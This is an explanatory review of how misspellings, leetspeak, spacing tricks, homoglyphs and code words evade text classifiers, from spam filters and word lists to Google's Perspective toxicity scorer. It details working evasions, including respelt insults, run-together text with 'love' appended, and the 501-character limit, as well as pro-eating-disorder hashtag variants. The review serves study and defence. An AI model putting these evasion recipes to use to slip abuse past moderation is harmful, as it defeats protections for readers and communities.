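# Typos, disguised spelling and algospeak against text classifiers

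## What a text classifier reads, and what a character change does to it

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to a category. Email services use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, and social networks and newspapers use them to find abusive comments among far more posts than their staff could read. Most classifiers compute a score and then use it to choose a category. A toxicity score, for instance, estimates on a scale from 0 to 1 how likely readers are to find a comment abusive. Google's Perspective API, which opened in 2017, made such scores widely available. Each site's operator chooses the score above which to remove a comment or send it to a human moderator.

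People may misspell a message to get it past a classifier. "You are an idiot" and "you are an 1d10t" mean the same to most readers of English, but a program may give them very different scores. Researchers usually call the altered text an attack, even though many people make these changes by accident. These character edits insert, delete, replace or swap characters. Such small edits can change the score a lot because of how the program splits up the text before doing anything else.

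### From text to tokens

The tokenizer cuts text into units called tokens. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as a lookup. The tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of strings, each string has a number, and each number points to a list of values (a vector) that the model uses in its computations. Two spellings that look almost identical can therefore lead to unrelated vectors.

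The oldest kind of vocabulary consists of whole words, and any word missing from it becomes an "unknown" token. Most language models since about 2018 instead use word pieces, keeping common words whole and splitting rarer ones into parts. Byte-pair encoding, a popular way to build such a vocabulary, starts from single symbols and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Because entries depend on frequency, a tokenizer built on web text may well have one for the typo "teh", while one built on edited prose probably doesn't. A vocabulary can also consist of single characters, or of bytes, the units in which computers store characters. The byte vocabulary of the model ByT5 has 259 entries, compared with more than 256,000 in some word-piece vocabularies.

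### A classifier small enough to work by hand

Take a classifier that works on whole words and whose training has picked out a single warning sign, the word "idiot". It starts from a bias of −1.5, a fixed number that makes "not toxic" the default. It adds 3 if "idiot" occurs and 0 for any other word. Call the total z. The logistic function then squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

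For "you are an idiot", z is −1.5 + 3 = 1.5, and the score is 0.82. If the comment is misspelled as "you are an idoit", the tokenizer has no entry for the last word and replaces it with the unknown token, which has weight 0. So z stays at −1.5 and the score is 0.18, the same as for "you are an architect". The calculation takes no account of how similar "idoit" is to "idiot". The designer could give the unknown token a positive weight, but then rare surnames and foreign words would also raise the score.

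A word-piece tokenizer can split an unfamiliar word into known pieces instead of marking it "unknown". The one in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that many later classifiers build on, takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, then the longest that matches the start of what remains, and so on to the end. If its vocabulary held "idiot", "id", "##o" and "##it" (the hash signs mark a piece that continues a word), and nothing longer that matched, "idiot" would become one token and "idoit" would become the three tokens "id", "##o" and "##it". The misspelling would not produce the token "idiot", so whatever the model learned about that token in training would have no effect.

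Real tokenizers behave the same way. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) gives the example of "natuee", a typo for "nature", which BERT's tokenizer splits into nat, ##ue and ##e. The same happens in newer and much larger models. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "young" is a single token, but "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". Some typos do less harm than others. "Robustnesss", an example from *Adv-BERT* (2020), splits into robust, ##ness and ##s, which preserves the part that carries the meaning.

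Fragmentation causes trouble when training has not tied the fragments to the meaning of the original word. Correctly spelled words break up too. BERT's tokenizer splits "moron" into mo and ##ron, as *Lone Pine at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) notes, and a classifier trained on enough insults can learn what that pair means. A large language model may cope with much worse. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a Chinese open model, held up when given Chinese text one character at a time.

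The vector for a misspelt word can differ greatly from the vector for the correct word. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes an experiment in which Benamar and colleagues compared the two for 100 real misspellings from each of three French collections. On a measure where identical directions score 100 per cent, the averages were 19 per cent for legal texts, 27 for emails and 39 for medical texts.

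The rest of the sentence can make up for some of this. *MockingBERT* (Jezabek and Singh, 2022) explains that in BERT each token starts with a vector that ignores context, and successive layers mix in information from the other tokens. A weighted sum, much like the toy's, then produces the output. A typo in an unimportant word therefore lowers accuracy only slightly. *Adv-BERT* measured this on film-review sentences that the model had to sort into positive and negative. Accuracy was 92.9 per cent on clean text, 91.7 with one typo in the least influential word of each sentence, 86.1 with the typo in a random word, and 69.0 with the typo in the most influential word. The insult in an abusive comment is very often the most influential word.

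In a model that reads characters or bytes instead of word pieces, a typo leaves the units around it unchanged. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) describes Perspective's move to a character-level model that year. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen language models that were alike in design and training data but had different tokenizers, then tested them on easy multiple-choice questions, such as the capital of France, with altered spelling. On English spelling errors, the byte-based model lost 4 per cent of its accuracy, against an average of 11 per cent. On noisier English text, with typos, lookalike characters, stray spaces and scanning errors, it lost 14 per cent, close to the average of 15. Because the models were answering simple factual questions, the results bear on moderation only indirectly. Byte models also need more computation to process the same amount of text.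 A hundred billion tokens covered about 100 gigabytes of text for the byte model and 471 for the model with Gemma-2's word pieces.

### Counting edits

Edit distance measures how far a disguised spelling is from the original. Its usual form, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. The distance from "idiot" to "1d10t" is 3, because three characters need replacing.

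The Levenshtein distance from "idiot" to "idoit" is 2, because swapping two neighbouring letters doesn't count as a single edit. One insertion or deletion would change the length of the word, and one replacement would change only one letter, but the spellings have the same length and differ in two positions. Turning one into the other therefore takes two replacements. A variant called Damerau–Levenshtein distance counts a swap of neighbours as one edit, so it helps to check which of the two a paper uses.

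A computer finds the distance by filling in a table. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of one string and the first j characters of the other. When either string is empty, the distance is the length of the other. Otherwise

D(i, j) = min[ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c ]

where c is 0 if the two characters at hand match and 1 if they don't. The three terms correspond to a deletion, an insertion, and a match or replacement.

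Edit distance is a crude measure of disguise. "Idiot" is one edit from "idiom", which is not an insult, and four from "i.d.i.o.t", which is. Edit distance also treats a change to a three-letter word like a change to a twelve-letter one. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (2019) divides the distance by word length for its comparisons, which addresses only the second problem.

### What the attacker can do, and how to score it

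A result about attacks means little without its threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker knows, may change and wants. A white-box attacker can use the model's internals to calculate which edit would move the score most. A black-box attacker can only submit texts and look at the outputs. Jezabek and Singh argue for the black-box assumption because companies typically host their models behind an interface, often with a limit on the number of queries. Somebody posting on a social network usually sees even less, only whether the post stays up.

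Eger and Benz (2020) point out in *From Hero to Zéroe* that a spammer wants spam to pass as ordinary mail and has no interest in making ordinary mail look like spam. Many experiments, however, count both kinds of error.

Three measures come up repeatedly. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered texts that the classifier gets right. Attack success rate is the share of those correctly classified texts that the classifier gets wrong after the attack alters them. Robust accuracy is the share of all texts that the classifier would still get right if each were altered in the worst way the threat model allows.

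Jezabek and Singh's attack on BERT could alter up to ten words in a text, with one edit per word and up to four attempts at each. On 500 film-review sentences, it reduced accuracy from 91.4 per cent to 42.2 per cent, which is worse than random guessing. If the sentences BERT had already misclassified stayed wrong, the attack succeeded on about 54 per cent of the rest. The 42.2 per cent figure is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the attack tried at most forty variants of a text and a more thorough search under the same rules might have found further errors. Papers often report accuracy under one attack as though it were the worst case, which overstates the classifier's robustness.

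### The kinds of disguise

| Disguise | "Idiot" might become | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental typo | idoit, idiott | characters |
| Deliberate misspelling | idiiiot | characters |
| Leetspeak (digits and symbols shaped like letters) | 1d10t | characters |
| Spacing and punctuation | i d i o t, i.d.i.o.t | characters |
| Homoglyphs (lookalikes with a different code) | іdiot, with a Cyrillic "і" | characters |
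| Sound-alikes | eediot | characters, or the whole word if the substitute is itself a word |
| Code words | walnut | the whole word |
| Emoji | 🤡 | usually the whole word, sometimes one letter |

The first five types of change in the table keep the word and alter only its characters, so edit distance applies to them and a program may be able to undo them. A code word shares letters with the word it replaces only by chance, so if someone writes "walnut" to mean "idiot", a spelling corrector will not recover the original. Algospeak, the altered language people use to try to avoid automated moderation, includes nearly every type in the table.

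Different character disguises affect the tokenizer in different ways. Punctuation can split a word before the tokenizer looks it up in its vocabulary, as in "I.d.i.o.t.s", which *ToxCCIn* (2021) cites from user comments. Leetspeak puts digits in words, so the tokenizer's rules for numbers apply. Altıntaş and colleagues note that GPT-4's tokenizer groups digits in threes, so "1337" (leetspeak for "leet") becomes "133" and "7". A homoglyph looks the same to a person as the character it replaces, but it prevents an exact match in any vocabulary, including a byte-level one.

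*Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* distinguishes three kinds of misspelling that experiments on accidental typos can use: natural ones collected from real writing, synthetic ones generated by rule, and hybrid ones, which are real misspellings inserted into new sentences. Synthetic misspellings are easy to produce, but a classifier's results on them may not carry over to what people type.

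Eger and Benz compared ten kinds of character change on RoBERTa, a successor of BERT. For toxic comments, they measured how reliably the model ranked toxic comments above harmless ones. At the heaviest setting, which aimed to alter 80 per cent of the words, inserting symbols inside words took about 30 percentage points off the clean result. Removing the vowels lowered it by 15 points, and phonetic respelling by at most 10. Hardly anybody disguises that many words, so the order of the changes by harm is probably more useful than the size of each drop.

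### Why people can still read it

In September 2003, a paragraph of jumbled words spread online with the claim that, according to research at Cambridge University, the order of the letters in a word is unimportant as long as the first and last are in place. Matt Davis, who studied language at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, had never heard of the research. The claim was traced to a 1976 doctoral thesis at Nottingham by Graham Rawlinson, who recalled that shuffling the middle letters had little or no effect on skilled readers' understanding. One fast reader noticed only four or five errors on a page.

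People can read words with jumbled letters, but they read them more slowly. In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) tracked the eyes of thirty students who read sentences in which about 40 per cent of the words had swapped letters. The students read normal sentences at 255 words a minute. Their speed fell to 227 when the swaps were inside words, 189 when they were at the ends and 163 when they were at the beginnings. The students answered comprehension questions well, though half of them said they had not understood a few words.

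Replacing letters slows reading much more. Rayner and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which reading time doubled when similar-looking letters replaced inner ones ("pncblem" for "problem"), and quadrupled when dissimilar letters replaced the first ones ("fyoblem"). "Probelm", "pncblem" and "fyoblem" are all two edits from "problem", so a limit on edit distance treats them the same even though they slow readers by different amounts.

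Leetspeak also replaces letters, but it seems to disrupt reading only slightly because the digits look like the letters they replace. In *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5* (2008), Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras flashed a string for a twentieth of a second, too briefly for conscious reading, and then timed how fast Spanish students who didn't know leetspeak recognised a real word. In the second of two experiments, the students took 558 milliseconds when the string was the word itself, 563 when it was a leetspeak version such as M4T3R14L, and 599 when the digits had the wrong shape, as in M6T2R76L. This is good evidence that readers tolerate a 4 for an A in a single word of six to eight letters, but weaker evidence about whole paragraphs of leetspeak.

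The 2003 paragraph was also an easy example. Davis pointed out that its rule barely changes short words, that words such as "the" stay intact and preserve the grammar, and that most of its swaps involve neighbouring letters and keep the sound of the word. The topic is also predictable. Few people will recognise "manslaughter" in "Magltheuansr" without help, though it follows the same rule. Context is only part of the explanation, however. In *Single Word Reading in the Real World*, Mirault and Grainger (2021) put single words on road signs in a driving simulation, and people found "Hihgway" harder to reject as a non-word than "Hifpway".

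Readers don't tolerate swapped letters equally well in every language. In *Cambridge University versus Hebrew University*, Velan and Frost (2007) showed sentences word by word to people who read both Hebrew and English. Swapping letters had little effect in English, but in Hebrew, performance on the altered words fell sharply. An attack that leaves text readable in English experiments may produce gibberish in other languages.

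Researchers account for these findings when they design attacks. Jezabek and Singh's attack leaves the first and last letters of a word alone for this reason, and they also checked by hand that people could still classify the results. Eger and Benz include a full shuffle of the letters "for completeness", without assuming that people can read it. Such rules are a proxy for the requirement that the intended reader still understands the message. A spammer writes to strangers and needs a spelling that almost anyone can decode at a glance, while a group with its own code words only needs its members to understand them.

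## Spam, swear-word lists and disguised spelling before 2017

The simplest text classifier is a list of banned words. A program compares each message, character by character, with every entry and blocks the message if it finds a match. "Idi0t" gets past an entry for "idiot" because its fourth character is a zero, and a computer stores a zero and an "o" as two unrelated codes.

The site's operator can add "idi0t" to the list, but there are too many spellings to list. If a writer may use "1", "!" or "l" for each "i", "0" for the "o", and "7" or "+" for the "t", the word has 4 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 96 spellings, before anyone adds a dot or doubles a letter. Operators therefore loosen the match, but this also catches harmless text. A program that looks for "idiot" inside longer words will find "idiotic", but also "idiotype", a term from immunology. One that reads digits as letters will catch "1d10t",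 but if "ass" is on the list, it will also block the number 455. One that ignores spaces will catch "i d i o t" but also, with the same list, "as suspected".

### The Scunthorpe problem

In April 1996, people in the English town of Scunthorpe found they could not open accounts with the American internet provider AOL. The second to fifth letters of the town's name spell an obscenity, and AOL's software looked for that string anywhere in a word. Smith (2016) recounts in *What Made Scunthorpe Famous* that customer support told one resident AOL now called the town "Sconthorpe". "We have renamed the town in order not to cause offense," a spokeswoman told the local paper, adding that technicians were working to remove the block. By 29 April the story had reached the RISKS Digest (1996), a mailing list about computer failures.

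AOL had got the town's name past its own filter by misspelling it. Hotmail suggested a similar fix in 2004, when it rejected the surname of a Scotsman, Craig Cockburn, and at first told him to spell it with a zero. His workplace email also had trouble with his job title, because "specialist" contains "Cialis", the name of a drug that spammers often advertise.

*Taboo toponymy*, a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, calls searching inside words much more dangerous than searching for whole words. Whole-word matching would have spared Scunthorpe, but it misses "idiots" if the list has only "idiot". It also blocks innocent uses of a listed word. Late in 1995 AOL banned "breast", then backed down after several days of protests by breast cancer patients, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's *AOL Censors Gay Video Titles* (1995).

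Operators can keep a second list of innocent words for the program to skip, but they usually learn which words to add from complaints. Smith notes that twenty years after the AOL case, a band could post on Facebook about its Scunthorpe show but couldn't pay to promote the post. In 2020 a similar filter on Twitter kept the name of Dominic Cummings, a British political adviser, out of the trending topics. Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again* quotes a report that misspellings such as #cummnings trended instead, and that Twitter then suggested them to people typing the name correctly.

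### Adding up the evidence

A statistical spam filter doesn't block a message because of a single word. It learns from labelled mail how strongly each word points to spam and adds up the evidence. The most popular kind in the early 2000s was naive Bayes, "naive" because it treats the words of a message as independent of one another. Its total is

log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

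The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each word then raises the total if it is more common in spam and lowers it if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

Suppose that half of all mail is spam, so the first term is 0, and that the threshold is 1. "Mortgage" occurs in 20 per cent of spam and 1 per cent of legitimate mail, which gives it a weight of log 20, or about 3.0. "Meeting" occurs in 1 per cent of spam and 10 per cent of legitimate mail, which gives it a weight of −2.3. If "mortgage" is the only word in a message that affects the total, the total is 3.0 and the filter blocks the message. The spammer can get it through by writing "m0rtgage", which the filter has never seen, to bring the total down to 0, or by keeping "mortgage" and adding "meeting" to bring it down to 0.7.

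Spammers disguised words by replacing letters and inserting spaces. Computerworld's *Uh-oh* reports a talk at MIT in which John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, pointed out that most recipients understand "V1agra" or "V i a g r a", but basic word-blocking software might not.

### Spam as a game with costs

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes the contest between spammer and filter as a game in which every change to a message reduces the spammer's payoff. A message's gap is the distance between its total and the threshold. The mortgage email above has a gap of 2. The spammer looks for the set of changes that lowers the total by at least the gap with the smallest loss of payoff. If even that loss is greater than the value of getting through, the spammer sends the message unchanged.

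The filter can then prepare for this. Given an innocent-looking message x′, it works out which spam messages the spammer would have turned into exactly x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P(x′ | spam, after the attack) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the spammer would change into x′

A message that would count as spam without the word "meeting" is now suspicious, because a spammer would add such a word to get past the filter.

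Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With the mildest of their three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 of the spam messages. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message. The filter that anticipated the attack missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, that filter missed 164 spam messages and the ordinary one missed 408.

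These results depend on generous assumptions: each side knows the other's costs, the spammer knows every weight in the filter, and the spammer believes the filter is still the ordinary one. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for many rounds with spammers adding words, it never settled. Words that spammers overused stopped looking innocent, so spammers dropped them, and the words looked innocent again. No version they tested let the spammer misspell words.

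### A spammer who has to experiment

Real spammers don't know the filter's weights. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how much a spammer could achieve just by sending test messages to an account behind the filter and seeing which ones were blocked. The spammer starts with the message they would like to send, with a penalty of one unit for each word they add or disguise.

Lowd and Meek's method begins with a legitimate message that gets through the filter and treats it as a heavily altered version of the spam. It undoes one change at a time, keeping the result whenever the message still passes. It also tries replacing two changes with one new change, and stops when neither step works. They proved that the result never has more than twice as many changes as the smallest possible disguise. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most effective change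 would do more than the two weakest current changes together, so the method would have found a replacement.

They tested it on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. One was naive Bayes, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but sets them to separate the two classes as well as possible. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median disguise took 23 changes against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy. No disguise took more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes. But the method needed a median of 261,000 test messages against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy, and it could not get started in 16 per cent of runs against the first and 28 per cent against the second. A spammer mailing millions of people might accept sending that many test messages, but somebody who wants to post one rude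 comment would not.

In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek studied only the effect of adding words. Adding random dictionary words hurt the spammer, because so much spam already contained them. Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked far better, and words chosen by testing them against the filter worked better still. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

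| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| From public text, without test messages | 112 words | 149 words |
| By testing until enough helpful words turn up | 59 words, 3,083 tests | 20 words, 4,262 tests |
| By testing and ranking to find the best words | 29 words, 61,982 tests | 9 words, 68,987 tests |

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than the other filter on ordinary mail, but it was easier to defeat by testing because it gave some words very large weights.

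Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. Adding up to 100 words per message cut the amount of spam that the naive Bayes filter blocked by 63 to 87 per cent, and the maximum entropy filter blocked almost none. Retraining on attacked messages brought both filters back to within about 1.5 per cent of their original performance. However, the spammer in this test kept using the same list of 1,000 words, so the result may not hold for a spammer who looks for new ones. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes another proposal, to give common words a neutral weight because any attacker could guess them.

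Disguised spelling got less attention. *Adversarial Learning* treats it as removing a word and counts that the same as adding one, whether or not a reader could still recognize the disguised word. The companion paper leaves disguised spelling to future work.

### Recovering the hidden word

A filter can learn from enough examples that "m0rtgage" signals spam, but spammers can keep inventing new spellings. In *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model*, Lee and Ng (2005) proposed restoring the original words before passing the text to an ordinary filter, an approach called normalisation. Hand-written matching rules were already used to detect disguised words, but the set Lee and Ng examined missed 6 of their 12 examples from real spam.

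A hidden Markov model describes how a hidden sequence produces an observed one. Here the hidden sequence is the letters the spammer had in mind, and the observed sequence is the symbols in the email. The model needs to include how likely each letter is to follow the letters before it and how likely each symbol is to stand for a given letter.

Lee and Ng took the letter probabilities from a dictionary of 45,475 words arranged as a tree. Words that start with the same letters share a branch, and at each fork the more common continuation gets a higher probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a word's branch gives roughly that word's frequency. They estimated the symbol probabilities from 160 lines of spam, which they had matched by hand to the intended text, and from measures of whether a symbol looks or sounds like a letter. Because "<" resembles "c", the model can decode it as "c"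 even if those lines contain no example of that substitution.

Take the string "f00l", with invented numbers. "Fool" makes up 3 in every 100,000 words and "feel" 30. A zero stands for an "o" with probability 0.1 and for an "e" with probability 0.002. The "f" and the "l" contribute the same to both words, so they can be left out:

fool: 0.00003 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0000003

feel: 0.0003 × 0.002 × 0.002 = 0.0000000012

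"Fool" wins by a factor of 250, although "feel" is ten times as common.

Comparing every possible sentence in this way would take far too long. The Viterbi algorithm reads one symbol at a time and keeps, for each position s in the tree, only the most probable path that ends there:

best(s, t) = max over s′ of [ best(s′, t−1) × P(s | s′) × P(symbol t | s) ]

After the first zero in "f00l", the model keeps the best path to "fo" and the best path to "fe", and extends both with the next symbol. At the end, it traces the best overall path back to recover the letters. It can handle the asterisk in "f*00l" by staying on the "f" for an extra step, and missing letters by moving to the next letter without using up a symbol.

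On 606 lines of real spam, the model recovered 796 of 849 disguised words, or 94 per cent. It turned "u.n sabscjbe" into "unsubscribe", but it also read a garbled "we can guarantee" as "the cuban guarantee". Judging by Lee and Ng's totals, it also got about 5 per cent of the undisguised words wrong, often because the dictionary lacked them, as when "dieting" became "editing" and "corvette" became "corbett". When Lee and Ng let the model spell out unknown words letter by letter, it got more of the text right overall but recovered only 781 of the disguised words. Gaps in the dictionary matter little for spam, since most of the words that give spam away are in the dictionary or easy to add, but they would matter more on a social network full of names and slang.

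The program was also slow. Even after Lee and Ng took shortcuts in the search, it processed only 240 characters a second, or about two dozen short emails a minute. Lee, Jeong and Choi later shrank the model in *Dynamically Weighted Hidden Markov Model for Spam Deobfuscation* by merging positions that produce symbols with the same probabilities. Neural spelling correctors eventually took over the task.

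Lee and Ng also tried simply detecting disguised words, which might be enough to identify spam because honest senders have little reason to disguise them. A simple classifier that counted features such as unknown words and symbols inside words got 70 per cent of lines right, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A version of the hidden Markov model got 84 per cent right. Ordinary email is full of typos, web addresses and emoticons, which make much of it look disguised.

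### A community that changed its spelling together

A spammer can spell a word differently in every message, since each recipient only has to read it once. But people find each other's posts by searching for the same hashtag, so a disguised hashtag is of little use until others adopt it.

This happened on Instagram among communities that promote eating disorders. Instagram stopped returning results for some of their hashtags and put warnings on others. Chancellor and colleagues (2016), in *Thyghgapp*, studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users had moved to altered spellings of the restricted tags. The title is one of these spellings, two edits away from "thighgap". The alterations grew more complex over time, and participation and support were 15 to 30 per cent higher in the groups that used them. According to Georgia Tech's announcement of the study, *Banning Words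 on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), posts under the altered tags also discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts in the larger community did. The team suggested leaving the tags searchable and adding links to sources of help.

The comparison cannot establish the claim in the announcement's full headline that banning words "makes it worse". People who learned a disguised tag may already have been the most committed members, and there was no similar community without restrictions for comparison. Other evidence favours moderation. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) compared discussions of eating disorders on Twitter/X, Reddit and TikTok, and found that weaker moderation, as on Twitter/X, allowed echo chambers to form and amplify pro-anorexia messages. Those platforms differ in many other ways, so the question remains open.

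The evidence for the finding about spelling is stronger. In *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) followed the same kind of community through more than two million posts. Altered spellings became more frequent and moved further from the originals. The title shows the pattern, with a second tag one edit from the first and a third tag two edits from it. Newcomers drove the change by adopting the most extreme spellings, and posts with those spellings received more likes. By then the spelling probably also signaled membership, which would give people a reason to keep changing it regardless of the filter.

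Members only had to notice that a tag had stopped working and copy one that still worked. They didn't need to send test messages or know a filter's weights. A moderator who blocks each popular variant is therefore always responding to a spelling that has already spread. Users can also avoid detection without disguising words. *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) describes how #proana first became #proanaa, and how users later stopped using hashtags and other textual clues, which left nothing for a text classifier to detect.

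## The Perspective toxicity scorer and its misspelling problem, 2017 to 2026

In 2016 the New York Times allowed comments on only about 10 per cent of its articles, because its staff read every comment before it appeared. On 23 February 2017 Google and its Jigsaw unit launched Perspective, a free service for scoring comments, meant to speed up such work. Google's announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, put the newspaper's load at 11,000 comments a day. A publisher could send high-scoring comments to a moderator, let readers sort comments by score, or show commenters their own score as they typed.

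The New York Times and Wikipedia had worked with Perspective for months before its launch, and The Economist and The Guardian had agreed to try it, according to Fortune (2017). Jigsaw (2021) announced that Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the tool. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models' outputs or prompts, and 29 used it to filter the models' training text.

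### What a score of 0.7 means

Jigsaw called a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Panels of ten people rated comments from "very toxic" to "very healthy", and the model learned from their ratings to score new comments.

Researchers often read the score as the share of readers who would find a comment toxic. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025), for example, takes 0.7 to mean 7 in 10 people. Hartmann and colleagues reject this reading because Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a collection in which half the comments were toxic, and hardly any real forum has that high a proportion.

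Suppose that 0.7 were exactly the right probability for a half-and-half collection. On a forum where one comment in ten is toxic, Bayes' rule gives

odds of being toxic = (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 0.26

which is a probability of about 0.21. A comment with a score of 0.7 would then be toxic only about one time in five. For somebody trying to evade moderation, though, it only matters whether the score falls below the site's threshold.

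### Nine sample phrases

Perspective's website let anyone type in a phrase and see its score, and it offered sample comments about climate change, Brexit and the American election. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) altered nine of these comments in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*. Their paper is dated 25 February, two days after the site opened. They could see the scores but not the model, and they tried different spellings of the abusive words until the score dropped. In a separate test, they left the spelling alone and negated the phrase, usually by adding "not".

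| Respelt words in the phrase | Original score | Score after respelling | Score after negation instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| idiiot | 84% | 20% | 73% |
| st.upid | 86% | 2% | 74% |
| i.diots, un.educated | 90% | 15% | 83% |
| idiiots, nationaalists, l.ies | 80% | 17% | 74% |
| st.upid, ig.norant | 91% | 11% | 84% |
| stuipd | 89% | 17% | 83% |
| id.iots | 90% | 12% | 81% |
| mo.ron | 80% | 13% | 65% |
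| S c r e w | 79% | 17% | 68% |

Respelling lowered the scores by 62 to 84 percentage points. Negation reverses the meaning but lowered them by only 6 to 15 points, so "It's not stupid and wrong" still scored 83 per cent. Perspective behaved much like the toy classifier that adds a fixed weight for "idiot" and nothing for "idoit".

A respelling that worked in one phrase also worked in others, so an attacker could build a reusable dictionary of them. This made evasion much easier than it was for the spammers in Lowd and Meek's experiments, who needed thousands of test messages because they saw only whether each one got through. A visible score shows whether each change helped.

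The test was small, however. The phrases contained blatant insults, and the table lists only the respellings that worked, not how many failed. Hosseini and colleagues noted that Perspective handled randomly misspelt toxic words somewhat better. They didn't check whether readers could understand the respellings, though few people would struggle with "st.upid". The experiment showed that easy evasions existed that week, but not how often an ordinary user would have found one.

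Hosseini and colleagues suggested training the model on misspelt insults, although they thought it impractical to cover every variant. They also proposed running a spelling corrector first, at the risk of more false alarms, and temporarily blocking users who repeatedly broke the rules. Jigsaw's product manager CJ Adams welcomed the research and invited academics to help find the model's shortcomings, according to the BBC's *Google's troll-hunting AI fooled by typos*.

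### Removed spaces and the word "love"

By the following year most of the nine respellings had lost much of their effect, evidently because Jigsaw had updated the model. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) retested them in *All You Need is "Love"* and got scores from 0.38 to 0.94, compared with 0.02 to 0.20 in 2017. The "idiiot" comment now scored 0.94, compared with 0.95 when spelled correctly. Dots still lowered scores somewhat, and "st.upid" brought one comment down from 0.92 to 0.38.

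Gröndahl and colleagues then removed all the spaces from the original nine comments and added "love" to the end of each. Every score fell to between 0.15 and 0.37, and Perspective labelled comments scoring below 0.40 unlikely to be toxic. *Hate speech detecting AIs are fools for "love"*, a summary by the Finnish research institute HIIT, gives the example "Ihateyou love".

They had also tried six kinds of change on seven hate speech detectors from earlier research. Two of these detectors worked on characters and five on words. The typos swapped two inner letters of a word. The table shows F1 scores for the hateful texts:

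F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful texts that the detector flags. A detector that misses every hateful text has a recall of 0.

| Change to the hateful texts | Two character detectors | Five word detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.43 to 0.76 |
| Typos | 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.23 to 0.40 |
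| Leetspeak | 0.59 to 0.61 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| A space inside each main word | 0.75 | 0.04 to 0.43 |
| All spaces removed | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| 10 to 50 common words added | 0.48 to 0.50 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| 10 to 50 words from harmless training texts added | 0.47 to 0.48 | 0.01 to 0.50 |

A word detector treats a comment with no spaces as one long unknown word, so its classification depends entirely on what it learned about unknown words. At least one of the five had learned to treat them as a sign of harmless text. Adding "love" makes a harmless classification more likely. With the spaces removed and "love" added, no word detector scored above 0.01, while the character detectors scored 0.52 and 0.55.

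The character detectors count short runs of characters, called n-grams, and give each one a weight. "Idiot" contains ten runs of two to five letters, from "id" to the whole word. "Idiiot" keeps six of them, so the detectors can still use much of the evidence. "Idoit" keeps only "id", which helps explain why swapped letters still hurt these detectors. Removing spaces hurts them too, probably because it destroys the runs that mark where words begin and end.

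Gröndahl and colleagues concluded that detectors that read characters rather than words withstood their attacks best. The reasoning is sound, but their comparison probably exaggerates the advantage. Both character detectors were trained on Wikipedia comments, which averaged 84 words, and all five word detectors on tweets, which averaged about 20. The training texts clearly mattered, because one design trained on two different sets of tweets scored 0.43 on one and 0.08 on the other after spaces were inserted. Neither kind of detector was attacked on the other kind's texts.

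Adding altered copies of the training texts helped against most of the changes. It brought the word detectors' scores on leetspeak back to between 0.33 and 0.77, but it barely helped them against removed spaces, because each run-together comment is a new "word". For the character detectors, deleting all spaces before both training and use made added or missing spaces irrelevant and lowered F1 by at most 0.03.

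Added words are a different problem because they leave the insult intact. Gröndahl and colleagues argue that classifiers judge the text as a whole, although a hateful comment stays hateful however much pleasant text surrounds it. Spammers had exploited the same weakness more than a decade earlier by adding "good words" to their messages. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, as Hartmann and colleagues report from a 2023 study, so anyone could have hidden an insult behind a long enough harmless opening.

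### An attack learned on another model

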